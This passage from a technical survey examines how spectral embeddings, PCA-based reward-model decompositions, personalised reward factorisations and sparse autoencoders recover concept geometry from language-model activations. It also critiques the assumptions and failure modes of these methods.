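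#### A case where the superposition equation fails

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the effects of the mean and standard deviation add, as the superposition equation requires. They fitted one curve to activations for different means with a standard deviation of 100, and another to activations for different standard deviations with a mean of 500. Adding the two displacements did not correctly predict the average activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation.

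The Manifold Probe could hide this kind of interaction. If the sample contained the same mix of standard deviations at every mean, a probe for the mean would return a curve averaged over all of them, which would not show that the curve's shape depended on the standard deviation. Fitting the probe separately for each standard deviation would reveal this dependence.

### Noise and gaps in labelled data

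Labels make random noise much less harmful because they show which activations to average. In the earlier noisy circle example, noise moved each point by 6.4. With 14,750 labelled activations, the same noise would change each vector u_k in the Manifold Probe by only about 0.05. But predictions for individual activations would still shrink towards the mean, and the curve would still include any other concept that varies with the label.

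Labels can conceal gaps in the data. If a sample has no works from the 1980s, the smoothness penalty joins the 1970s to the 1990s with a cubic curve, regardless of how the model represents the 1980s. Modell's map covers a rectangle that includes parts of the sea, Canada and Mexico where the sample has no places, and the penalty fills these areas in the same way. SMDS uses its formula to calculate distances across a gap. A neighbourhood graph can at least reveal some gaps by splitting into disconnected pieces.

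| Failure | Manifold Probe | SMDS | Linear field probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated eigendirections | Less likely, and labels can reveal a missing direction | Removed from the target, since the analyst chooses its coordinates | Can return in the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix |
| Noise | Reduced if other concepts are independent of the label | Reduced under the same condition, but can affect which shape wins | Reduced under the same condition |
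| Boundary bias | Removed for linear features, but curved ones become too straight | Removed from the target, though predictions still shrink towards the mean | Can return in plots of the leading eigenvectors |
| Holes | Filled in by the penalty | Filled in by the distance formula | Undetected between the chosen values |
| New failure: finding a shape that the analyst supplied | Smooth shapes favoured by the penalty | The best candidate on the list | Curves created by the classifier or by cosine similarity |

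An analyst can check whether the fitting method supplied a curve's shape by comparing the curve with plain averages of the activations for each year. These averages use labels but no smoothness penalty, list of shapes or classifier. The analyst can split the works from each year into two random halves, average each half, and take inner products between averages from opposite halves. The two halves have independent errors, so noise adds no systematic offset to these inner products. If the fitted curve is correct, its inner products should match them after both sets are centred, including for pairs of years far apart.

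## Reward models: finding preference directions in activations

A reward model gives each answer a single score, but people prefer answers for different reasons and often disagree. Some researchers therefore look for several directions in a reward model's activations, hoping that each one encodes a separate preference, such as a taste for humour or for scientific rigour. Each label in their data records only which of two answers someone preferred, so it contains less information than a release year.

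The reward head computes a score w·φ, where w is a learned vector and φ is the activation for a prompt and an answer. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers the first of two answers with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Only the difference z = φ(preferred) − φ(rejected) therefore matters, and training adjusts w to make w·z positive for most pairs.

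### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for preference directions with PCA. Their method, Decomposed Reward Models, works as follows:

1. Record the activations for both answers in each of 550,000 pairs and compute the differences z.
2. Apply PCA to the differences and keep the 50 leading eigenvectors.
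3. Add the negative of each eigenvector, since PCA leaves the sign arbitrary but a preference has a definite direction. This gives 100 heads.
4. For a new user or attribute, weight the heads by how well they predict a few labelled pairs, and add them up.

They tested the decomposed heads individually on five attributes and compared them with a single head trained on the same pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the single head and the best decomposed head for each attribute, using activations from two existing reward models.

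| Attribute | Gemma-2B-RM, single head | Gemma-2B-RM, best head | Llama3-8B-RM, single head | Llama3-8B-RM, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.719 | 0.899 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.912 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.981 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.964 |
| Humour and entertainment | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.893 | 0.952 |

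#### What the best of 100 heads would score by chance

Luo and colleagues chose the best head for each attribute on the same examples they used to score it, which favours heads that scored well by chance. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of 80 to 104 examples. If a head guessed at random on 80 examples, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√80 = 0.056. The best of 100 such heads would average 0.64, or 2.5 standard deviations above 0.5, and would reach 0.69 about one time in 20. With 104 examples, the best head would average 0.62. The accuracies in the table are therefore too high for chance alone to explain.

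Coin flips are too easy a baseline, however. The funnier answers in a test set probably differ from the others in similar ways, so even an arbitrary direction can be right about most of them or wrong about most of them. A fairer baseline is a set of random directions, which Luo and colleagues also tested. They used five labelled pairs per attribute to weight the heads, and obtained these average accuracies over the five attributes:

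| Source of activations | Single head | Random directions, uniform | Random directions, Gaussian | PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.771 | 0.900 |
| Llama3-8B-RM | 0.844 | 0.823 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 0.746 | 0.630 | Not reported | 0.796 |

On Gemma-2B-RM, uniform random directions achieved 72% of PCA's improvement over the single head. Much of the benefit on this model came from having many directions and a few labels from the test attribute, which the single head did not have. PCA beat the better random set by at least five points on every model, so the leading eigenvectors contain more information about these attributes than arbitrary directions. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the reported standard deviations cover different choices of the five labelled pairs but not different draws of the random directions.

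The leading eigenvector had the highest overall accuracy of any head and about matched the trained single head. Luo and colleagues take this as support for a link between PCA and preference learning. But Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM are already reward models, and their training probably separated the activations of good and bad answers along the original reward direction, which PCA would then find. The leading eigenvector of gemma-2-9b-it, an ordinary chat model, would be a better test, but they report only the combined heads' accuracy for that model.

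### Does preference learning lead to PCA?

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using PCA. They assume that the differences z have been centred, so that their average is zero, and maximize

J(w) = E[log σ(w·z)] − λ‖w‖²,

where E is the average over pairs and λ is a positive penalty. The gradient is E[(1 − σ(w·z))z] − 2λw. For small scores, they replace 1 − σ(x) with ½ + cx for some constant c. The ½ drops out because z has mean zero, which leaves cΣw = 2λw, where Σ = E[zzᵀ]. This is an eigenvector equation, so they conclude that the learned direction can match an eigenvector of Σ.

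The argument fails once c has its actual value. The following correction is a derivation from their equations, not a result they report. Since 1 − σ(x) ≈ ½ − x/4, c is −¼ and the equation becomes

Σw = −8λw.

Σ has no negative eigenvalues, because v·Σv is the average of (v·z)² for any vector v. The only solution is therefore w = 0.

This holds without the approximation. The function log σ is concave, so E[log σ(w·z)] is at most log σ(w·E[z]) = log σ(0) = −log 2, which w = 0 achieves. Fixing the length of w at 1, as Luo and colleagues do at the start of their argument, rules out the zero solution but still does not lead to PCA. To second order, the objective is then −log 2 − w·Σw/8, which is largest for the direction with the smallest variance, the one PCA ranks last.

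#### The solution with the mean left in

Centring removes the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, which is the main thing a linear reward learns from. If μ = E[z] is not zero, the same approximation gives μ/2 − Σw/4 − 2λw = 0, so

w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ.

Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s, the solution w has component 2m/(s + 8λ), where m is μ's component along the same eigenvector. A direction gets weight only if preferred answers differ from rejected ones along it on average, and for the same average difference, directions with more variance get less weight. With a very large penalty, w is proportional to μ.

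Suppose the differences between chosen and rejected answers are normally distributed along two directions. Along the first, which might encode length, they have mean 0 and variance 9. Along the second, they have mean 1 and variance 1. PCA ranks length first, although length predicts preferences no better than chance. The formula gives length zero weight and puts all the weight on the second direction, which predicts 84% of the choices.

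#### Where the labels enter

Luo and colleagues used the default PCA in scikit-learn, a Python library, which subtracts the mean. Without this subtraction, the result would not depend on the labels at all. If someone had preferred the other answer, z would change to −z, but zzᵀ would stay the same, so Σ is identical for every possible set of labels. The centred matrix, Σ − μμᵀ, depends on the labels only through the subtraction of μμᵀ, which lowers the variance along the average preference.

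The method does use labels when it adapts to a new attribute, weighting each head in proportion to exp(−L), where L is the head's average loss on the labelled pairs. The losses of a head w and its negative differ by exactly the average of w·z, so whichever of the two agrees with the average difference in those pairs gets more weight. When the scores are small, the weighted sum is approximately the projection of that average difference onto the 50 eigenvectors. The labels thus bring back the kind of information that centring removed, and they determine the direction within the subspace chosen by PCA.

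This explains why the method can work even though the argument for it fails. It also affects how to interpret the correlation of about 0.87 between the head weights for storytelling and humour. The correlation mostly compares the average differences in two small sets of pairs, which may share features, such as a livelier style, that define neither attribute.

#### Harmonics among the heads

If the two answers to a prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, Σ is twice the average within-prompt covariance of the activations. PCA of the differences is then almost the same as PCA of the activations with the effect of the prompt removed, so the harmonics found for years and character counts could also appear here.

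For example, if a model represents answer length along a bent curve, one component might increase with length while a later one is high for both very short and very long answers. Treating them as two preferences would count length twice. The second component could still be useful, because a linear reward can favour answers of medium length by giving it a negative weight, which would be impossible if the activations lay on a straight line.

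Luo and colleagues found that heads 9 and 26 tied as the best for user-friendliness on Gemma-2B-RM. One could be a harmonic of the other, but they did not test for harmonics. The regression test would help show whether it is.

### LoRe and the ban on negative weights

Another approach learns the directions and each person's preferences together. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give user u the reward

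r_u = φ·Vw_u,

where the K columns of V are directions shared by all users and w_u contains that user's weights. For a new user, the method keeps V fixed and fits only the K weights, which takes few examples. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also represents each user's reward as a combination of shared reward functions and infers it from about ten responses.

LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With only one direction, every user therefore has a weight of 1 and the same reward, so LoRe cannot represent two users with opposite tastes. Goldberg and colleagues attributed the collapse of long strips to a constraint on variance, and LoRe's constraint also rules out the correct answer. But LoRe does not solve an eigenproblem, and its constraint would have the same effect however the activations varied.

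Under this restriction, K + 1 columns can replace K columns with signed weights. For example, two opposite columns, v and −v, can represent any preference along one line, and three columns that form a triangle around zero can produce a reward in any direction in a plane.

#### A formatting error in the data

Bose and colleagues reported an accuracy of 71.0% on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries, compared with 62.5% for one reward shared by everyone. These numbers are unreliable because a model could identify the preferred answer from its punctuation, including in the test data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that the released code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks.

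When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, LoRe's test accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly the level of the pretrained reward model. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the formatting error had affected the published accuracies.

Before the correction, every column of V converged on the direction that encoded the punctuation. This looks just like repeated eigendirections, but here the cause was a single feature in the data that predicted every label. Correcting the data removed the problem.

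### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues propose a variant of LoRe that allows negative weights and splits each user's weights into a shared part and an individual part, w_u = w̄ + δ_u. The vector Vw̄ is a direction for the whole population, and Vδ_u is user u's departure from it. Separate penalties limit the size of each part. Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single shared reward, so an analyst can measure how much the individual parts add.

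#### Planted preferences

A test of whether the method can find individual preferences used 60 artificial users with known tastes over ten concepts. All the users judged answers from the same pool of 1,200, and for 37% of the distinct pairs, two users preferred opposite answers. With one direction, LoRe had an accuracy of 0.509, while Reward Basis Decomposition had 0.890. With two directions, LoRe reached 0.888, as expected from the geometry.

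The high accuracy with one direction also shows a weakness of the test. A single direction with signed weights can only represent how much each user likes or dislikes one thing. Since this was enough to predict 89% of the choices, most of the planted disagreement probably lay along one axis. In separate tests, the recovered direction was closest to the user's own true direction for only about half of the users.

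Bose and colleagues also used simulated users, but gave them preferences that were non-negative mixtures of ten existing reward models, so LoRe's restriction could not hurt its performance. Each method therefore did well on simulated users that fit its assumptions.

#### Real preferences

On real data, the individual parts made no measurable difference. Eldagla and colleagues took 200 users, with a median of 225 pairs each, from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The pretrained reward model was 64.0% accurate, and Reward Basis Decomposition was 3 percentage points more accurate. LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate than the pretrained model because it overfitted, scoring 99.5% on its training pairs and 61% on test pairs.

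The shared direction accounted for the whole gain. Setting every δ_u to zero changed the accuracy by 0.0007, with a standard deviation of 0.0019. Removing the penalty on δ_u or restricting the analysis to the 37 users with at least 250 pairs also made no difference. For new users, the shared direction alone had an accuracy of 0.666. Adapting it to a user's own choices gave 0.654 with 5 pairs and 0.661 with 50.

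In PRISM, a user's own direction also did no better than a randomly chosen user's. This is weaker evidence because PRISM has far fewer pairs per user. Suppose someone chooses the funnier answer 60% of the time. In 15 pairs, there is a 21% chance that they would choose the less funny answer more often, so even an analyst who knew exactly which direction encoded humour would often get the sign of that person's preference wrong. With 135 pairs, about what the typical Community Alignment user has for training, the chance falls to about 1%.

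Eldagla and colleagues also planted preferences in PRISM's real activations. They removed the existing preference along a chosen direction, then added an artificial one that was positive for half the users and negative for the others. With 15 pairs per user, test accuracy rose from 0.54 without the signal to 0.83 with it. A user's own direction had an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.57 for one direction shared by all users.

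However, the planted signal was very strong. The weakest version reported was half as long as a typical difference between two answers. If such a difference were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would be 1/64 of its length, so the planted component would be 32 times as large. The control rules out individual preferences of that strength and form, but it could have missed weaker ones. Repeating the test with progressively weaker signals would show where detection fails.

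### Which directions have a meaning

In Reward Basis Decomposition, the individual columns of V have no fixed meaning, so an analyst can't reliably give each one a name such as "humour". For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and every w_u with R⁻¹w_u leaves all the scores and penalties unchanged, because R and R⁻¹ cancel.

If a user has weights a and b on columns v₁ and v₂, then the columns v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, with weights (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, give that user exactly the same reward. If v₁ encoded humour and v₂ encoded rigour, neither new column would encode either one alone. Eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue can also mix, but separating the eigenvalues determines their directions, whereas here every mixture fits equally well whatever the data. LoRe's restriction narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it, because a slightly larger triangle around the same users can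 represent the same rewards. PCA returns definite directions, up to sign, when the eigenvalues differ, but only because it requires the directions to be perpendicular and orders them by variance, and people's preferences need not follow either rule.

Eldagla and colleagues therefore analyse only Vw̄ and V(w̄ + δ_u), which do not depend on R. Even these are hard to interpret as vectors. When they fitted the shared direction separately to two halves of 941 Community Alignment users, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92 and their accuracies differed by 0.002.

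Both results are possible because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Cosine similarity counts every direction equally, but two reward vectors that differ only along directions in which the activations barely change give almost the same scores. Comparing scores on the same answers is therefore a better test of whether two reward directions agree.

The same difficulty affects attempts to name a direction. Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared direction with 11 concept directions, each computed from pairs of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to differ in one concept. The largest cosine similarity was 0.08. This is higher than random directions would give, but the concept directions were unstable. When two language models each wrote texts for six concepts from the same instructions, the two resulting directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of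 0.67. For repetition, the similarity was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposed.

Their results are also relevant to the formula w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹μ. On Community Alignment, the plain average difference μ predicted 63.8% of test choices, about the same as the pretrained head, while the fitted shared direction predicted 70.5% in the same analysis. We would expect this improvement if correcting for variance helps. But a separate logistic regression, which also fits a single direction, reached only 64.9%, so the strength of the penalty may matter as much as the method.

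### Preferences that form a cycle

A single score per answer cannot represent some preferences, even with perfect data. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

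Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same probabilities to show why no scalar reward can fit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 2/3 requires a score difference of log 2. Going around the cycle, the three differences would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

for any scores, because each one appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

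The scalar reward with the lowest loss gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. A strict ranking agrees with at most 56% of the individual judgements, while predicting each pair's majority separately would agree with 67%.

Giving each person a separate reward solves this example. If each person gives 1 to the best answer, 0 to the middle one and −1 to the worst, their scores for A, B and C are (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). The three vectors add up to zero, so they lie in a plane. Reward Basis Decomposition could represent all three people with two directions, and LoRe could with three. Neither method could represent one person whose choices formed a cycle.

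#### Richer activations

Dong and colleagues also prove that a reward's excess loss, which is how much worse its predictions are than the true preference probabilities, splits exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from answers that cannot be distinguished by their activations. The agreement cost comes from preferences that can be recovered from the activations but that the reward does not fit, including any cycles among them.

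Suppose the activations in the example do not distinguish A from C. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so on average the merged answers and B look equally good. The embedding loss is 0.057 per pair, in natural-log units, and the agreement cost is zero. If the activations distinguish all three answers, the embedding loss is zero, but the best possible reward has an agreement cost of 0.057. Distinguishing A from C therefore reveals the cycle but does not reduce the sum of the embedding loss and the agreement cost.

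Dong and colleagues tested this on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. With more embedding dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, which the researchers present as a tradeoff.

Cycles alone cannot produce that minimum. In the experiments on simulated preferences, each larger representation contains all the information in the smaller one, so an unrestricted reward head could do at least as well without using the added dimensions. Adding dimensions therefore never raises the lowest possible loss. If the measured loss does rise, the cause must be the fitting method or a restriction on the reward. In practice, a reward model with richer activations might also overfit a limited number of comparisons, whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

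### Spectral and other causes

Only the problems that come from ranking directions by variance are spectral. The table separates them from the others.

| Problem | Method or data | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction that people do not care about comes first | Decomposed Reward Models | Spectral: PCA ranks by variance | Using the labels to choose directions |
| Several heads encode one attribute | Decomposed Reward Models, possible but untested | Spectral: harmonics of a bent curve | Testing whether earlier heads predict later ones |
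| Opposite tastes do not fit on one direction | LoRe | Constraint: no negative weights | Signed weights or one more direction |
| All columns encode punctuation | LoRe's released code | Data: a formatting error | Identical formatting |
| Individual columns have no fixed meaning | Reward Basis Decomposition | The factorization: V and the weights matter only as a product | Comparing complete reward directions |
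| Individual weights do not improve predictions | PRISM and Community Alignment | Unresolved: preferences may be absent, weak or nonlinear | More pairs per user and weaker planted signals |
| Majority preferences form a cycle | Any single scalar reward | Scalar output | A score for each person, or predictions for each pair |

Boundary bias and holes have no direct counterpart in these methods, because none of them uses a neighbourhood graph.

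Rescaling the activations can help identify a spectral cause. Multiplying one coordinate by ten can make it dominate the first principal component, just as rescaling the swiss roll changed which direction came first. The same rescaling does not change the scores of the best linear reward fitted without a penalty, because dividing that coordinate's weight by ten cancels it out. If the ranking of "preferences" changes after such a rescaling, the ranking depends on the units of the activations as well as on people's choices.

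## Why activations are not samples from a known manifold

Ting and Jordan could tell that Laplacian eigenmaps had lost the width of the S-curve because they had made the S-curve from a flat rectangle. The mathematical guarantees for spectral embeddings also assume that the data are sampled from an existing manifold. Nobody has such a manifold for a model's activations, which weakens the guarantees and makes it harder to say what counts as a failure.

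### What the convergence theorems assume

Calder and García Trillos (2019), in *Improved spectral convergence rates for graph Laplacians on epsilon-graphs and k-NN graphs*, prove that the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian approach those of the manifold under these assumptions:

- The points are independent random draws from a single distribution.
- They lie exactly on one smooth, connected manifold with the same intrinsic dimension m everywhere.
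- The density of the draws varies smoothly and stays above zero on the whole manifold.
- The number of points n grows without limit, while the neighbourhoods shrink, but not too fast.

The error then falls roughly as n^(−1/(m+4)), so halving it takes about 32 times as many points on a curve and 64 times as many on a surface. *Spectral Convergence of the connection Laplacian from random samples* (Singer and Wu, 2013) also covers uneven sampling and manifolds with a boundary. These theorems guarantee recovery of the manifold's own modes, including harmonics, and none of them involves a true chart. Researchers use a known chart only when they test methods on shapes such as the swiss roll.

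#### A fixed number of values

The twelve months give only twelve positions on the circle, and recording more prompts per month reduces noise without adding new positions. For graphs that link each point to its k nearest neighbours, Calder and García Trillos's rate requires k to be much smaller than n but at least a constant times n^(4/(m+4)) · (log n)^(m/(m+4)). With n = 12, m = 1 and the unknown constant set to 1, this lower limit is 8.8, so each month would need nine neighbours, which is not much smaller than twelve.

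Spectral embedding can still work on as few points as the twelve months of the year. If the months are equally spaced and the graph links each one to the two beside it, the modes are exact samples of sines and cosines. But an analyst who gets a strange result cannot add more months to check whether it disappears.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, note that a language model has a finite vocabulary, so its token embeddings form a finite set of points, with intrinsic dimension zero. The same is true of activations from texts of limited length. A finite sample from a swiss roll also has dimension zero, but we can draw more points from the surface. There may be no more points to draw between two neighbouring tokens, in which case a curve joining them is an idealization.

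#### A density that the researcher chooses

Researchers choose the prompts, so they also choose the sampling density. Suppose activations for the years 1900 to 2000 lie evenly along a straight line, but the sample contains nine times as many works per year after 1950 as before. If the analyst links all works within a fixed distance, the modes of the unnormalized graph Laplacian approximately satisfy −(ρ²f′)′ = λρf, where ρ is the density. In the first nonconstant mode, the years before 1950 take up 99% of the coordinate's range. Reversing the proportions would give the later years 99%, with no change to the model. Diffusion maps can correct for uneven density, but only with enough points to estimate it.

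Prompts are not independent draws either. If an analyst inserts 100 different years into one prompt template, all 100 activations share whatever the template contributes. Adding more years to the same template cannot show whether the curve they form would look the same in other texts.

### Whether there is one manifold

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether token embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before its first layer processes them, lie on a single manifold. For each token, they counted how many others lie within a distance r. Doubling r multiplies this count by four on a flat surface, and by 2^m on an m-dimensional manifold. A plot of log count against log r should therefore be a straight line with slope m, and a significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold.

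They also tested a weaker hypothesis, that of a fibre bundle, which is roughly a manifold thickened in extra directions. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall once r exceeds the thickness, but it cannot rise. The table shows how many tokens violated each hypothesis.

| Model | Tokens | Violate manifold | Violate fibre bundle, smaller radii | Violate fibre bundle, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
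| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand violated the manifold hypothesis. A manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so a few clear violations are enough to reject the hypothesis. The test gives no evidence that the other tokens have smooth neighbourhoods. Several of the tokens that violated the fibre-bundle hypothesis, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning, which may be why their neighbourhoods are irregular.

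A manifold that curves very sharply could also produce a violation, because the test is valid only at distances below the manifold's reach. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

They also argue that the dimension varies too much between tokens for a single manifold. In GPT2, the middle half of the estimates at smaller radii ran from 20 to 531, with a median of 389. These estimates are hard to take literally, because at dimension 389 the number of tokens within the radius would grow from one to all 50,257 while the radius grew by 2.8%. An estimate this high mainly means that a token's neighbours are almost equally far away, as on the noisy circle in 4,096 dimensions.

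#### From embeddings to activations

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for token embeddings but argues that later layers organize activations onto a low-dimensional manifold. Robinson and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a generic transformer passes irregularities on to its output. By their estimates at smaller radii, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B meet these conditions, while GPT2 and Llemma7B do not. The theorem does not show what a particular trained model does with the irregularities.

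The argument for a manifold in later layers relies on estimates of intrinsic dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer show to be unreliable. Common estimators use the ratio of a point's distances to its farther and nearer neighbours. If the two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, the simplest formula gives 1/log(2/1) = 1.4. Adding 5 to both distances raises the estimate to 1/log(7/6) = 6.5, although this change gives no reason to think the data has more dimensions.

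Schulte and Rügamer tested three language models on 10,000 prompts from Wikipedia and found that, in the early layers, the distances to the nearest and the 64th-nearest neighbour grew by similar amounts and the estimated dimension rose. But they also prove that the true dimension cannot rise from layer to layer, because each layer can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor and so cannot turn a curve into a surface.

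This proof is more convincing for image models than for language models. It applies to a layer's whole output, but the language-model experiments used only the last token's activation. That activation also receives information from earlier tokens, so its set of possible values could gain dimensions without contradicting the theorem. The sensitivity to nearly equal distances is a problem for both kinds of model.

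*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes only the weaker assumption that a smooth manifold approximates the data within each sufficiently small neighbourhood. That assumption could justify fitting a plane to each neighbourhood, as LTSA does, but not treating the modes of the whole graph as coordinates of one shape.

Claims about months or years concern only one concept's contribution to the activation, so they don't require all activations to lie on a single manifold. The months could form a clean circle even if the full set of token activations is irregular. But a neighbourhood graph uses whole activations, and under superposition these form many overlapping pieces. The activation for a text about a year and a city lies on a different piece from the activation for a text about a year alone, and the two pieces can have different dimensions.

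### Sparse autoencoders on curved concepts

A sparse autoencoder needs neither a neighbourhood graph nor a single manifold, but *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every type of sparse autoencoder assumes a particular structure for concepts, which affects what it can detect.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the learned directions can represent a curve or surface:

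- In capture, a small, fixed group of directions spans the whole shape.
- In shattering, different directions cover separate parts of it.
- In dilution, many directions overlap, and no small group is enough.

The planted test contained 48 shapes, six versions of each of eight types, including circles, spheres and swiss rolls. Allowing very few active directions led to shattering, and allowing many led to dilution.

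They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Reconstructing a concept's shape took many more directions than the shape has dimensions. They classify this as dilution. When the concept was calendar years, some directions responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who inspected one such direction would find a pattern in the digits but no sign of a curve.

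An analyst therefore has to find out which directions belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped directions that point in similar ways. Bhalla and colleagues found that this method did not separate colours, days and temperatures, but that statistics on which directions are active together did. When they applied their preferred statistic to the whole autoencoder, they recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, along with an unexpected group that seems to encode uncertainty in scientific measurements. This last group has no reference shape to compare it with, so it remains a hypothesis to test.

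The fragmentation also helps explain why two training runs can produce different directions. Many sets of directions can cover the same circle equally well.

### Equally good codes with different shapes

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an exact example of this ambiguity. Four artificial neurons encode a point x on a circle. Neuron i outputs max(0, w_i·x), and the four vectors w_i point in directions 90° apart. Rotating all four vectors by an angle φ doesn't affect how well the neurons encode x, because subtracting the outputs of opposite neurons still recovers x exactly.

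However, the similarities between activations change with φ. For four test points at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the inner product between neighbouring points is sin φ · cos φ, which is 0 when φ = 0 and ½ when φ = 45°. After centring, the variances of the three principal components are in the ratio 1 : 1 : (1 − 2 sin φ cos φ). PCA therefore shows a regular tetrahedron when φ = 0 and a flat square when φ = 45°, although both codes contain the same information about the circle.

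The effect also appeared in trained networks. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders on rotated copies of one handwritten character. The similarity between two fixed rotations depended on the offset φ that a network happened to learn (correlation 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not.

With more neurons of the same width, the largest change in cosine similarity falls quickly, from 0.5 with four neurons to about 0.1 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. Narrower neurons make it larger again. The codes are also interchangeable only for tasks that treat all positions on the circle alike. Months do not fully meet this condition, since a question about Christmas singles out December. Differences between two models' month circles could therefore matter, but they do not by themselves show that the models handle months differently.

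### Circles from word statistics and circles from calculation

Similar shapes can also have different origins. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Its vectors for the months formed a circle, and so did the months in a PCA of the word lists. Related words had similar vectors, so the presence of "December" helped the autoencoder reconstruct "Christmas".

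In another experiment, a network learned the relative direction of pairs of US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair occurred only once, so the data contained no correlations from which the network could derive a map. It still formed one, because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to find a direction. A linear probe located cities that were not in the probe's training data with an average R² of 0.98.

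Prieto and colleagues call such coordinates value-coding features and contrast them with presence-coding features, which record whether something, such as the word "cat", is present. They then removed parts of the vectors:

| Condition | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete vectors | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
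| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The definition of a value-coding feature is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of shape. Such a feature is a number that a linear function can recover, but a linear function can also recover the sine and cosine of the month if word statistics place the months on a circle. A language model could also learn the circle from word statistics and then use it to calculate dates. To establish where the shape came from, researchers need to know whether the training data contain the matching correlations. They need an experiment such as this removal to find out whether the model uses the shape.

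### What "distortion" means without a true chart

A swiss roll is made by rolling up a flat sheet, so the flat sheet is known to be the correct embedding. For a model's representations of years, calendar time is an obvious coordinate but not the only possible one. In GPT-2 small, the distances between these representations matched a logarithmic scale that stretches recent decades. This scale distorts calendar time, but finer distinctions between recent years might be useful to a model trained on more text about them.

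Spectral methods give no basis for choosing between such charts, and even a complete list of eigenvalues does not determine a shape. Candanedo and Patiño note that two drums of different shapes can have the same frequencies.

An analyst can still measure how much an embedding distorts the activations. If evenly spaced activations become compressed at the ends of a Laplacian embedding, the method caused the compression, and comparing the embedding with distances along the original curve will reveal it. Uneven spacing in the activations themselves may instead be how the model represents the concept.

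Straightening the curve that represents character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku would give a better chart of the count, but the model needs the bend to compare the count with the line width. The correct shape therefore depends on whether the analyst wants to locate values or explain the model's calculation.

### What can replace a known answer

#### Planted controls

Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 shapes with equal average size and random orientations. Real concepts differ in strength and often vary together, so a method that works on the planted shapes may not work on real concepts.

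Planting a shape in real activations is a harder test, but the shape must not be too easy to find. PRISM, for example, planted a preference signal much stronger than a real one is likely to be. To test for repeated eigendirections, an analyst could add a flat 3 by 1 rectangle to real activations and shrink it step by step until the method no longer recovers its width. This would show what the method can miss, and a null control without the rectangle would show whether it also finds shapes that do not exist.

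#### Predictions from training statistics

Karkada and colleagues predicted the curves for months and years from word co-occurrence. Such predictions are strongest when researchers make them before examining the model, because they can't then adjust the expected shape to fit the result.

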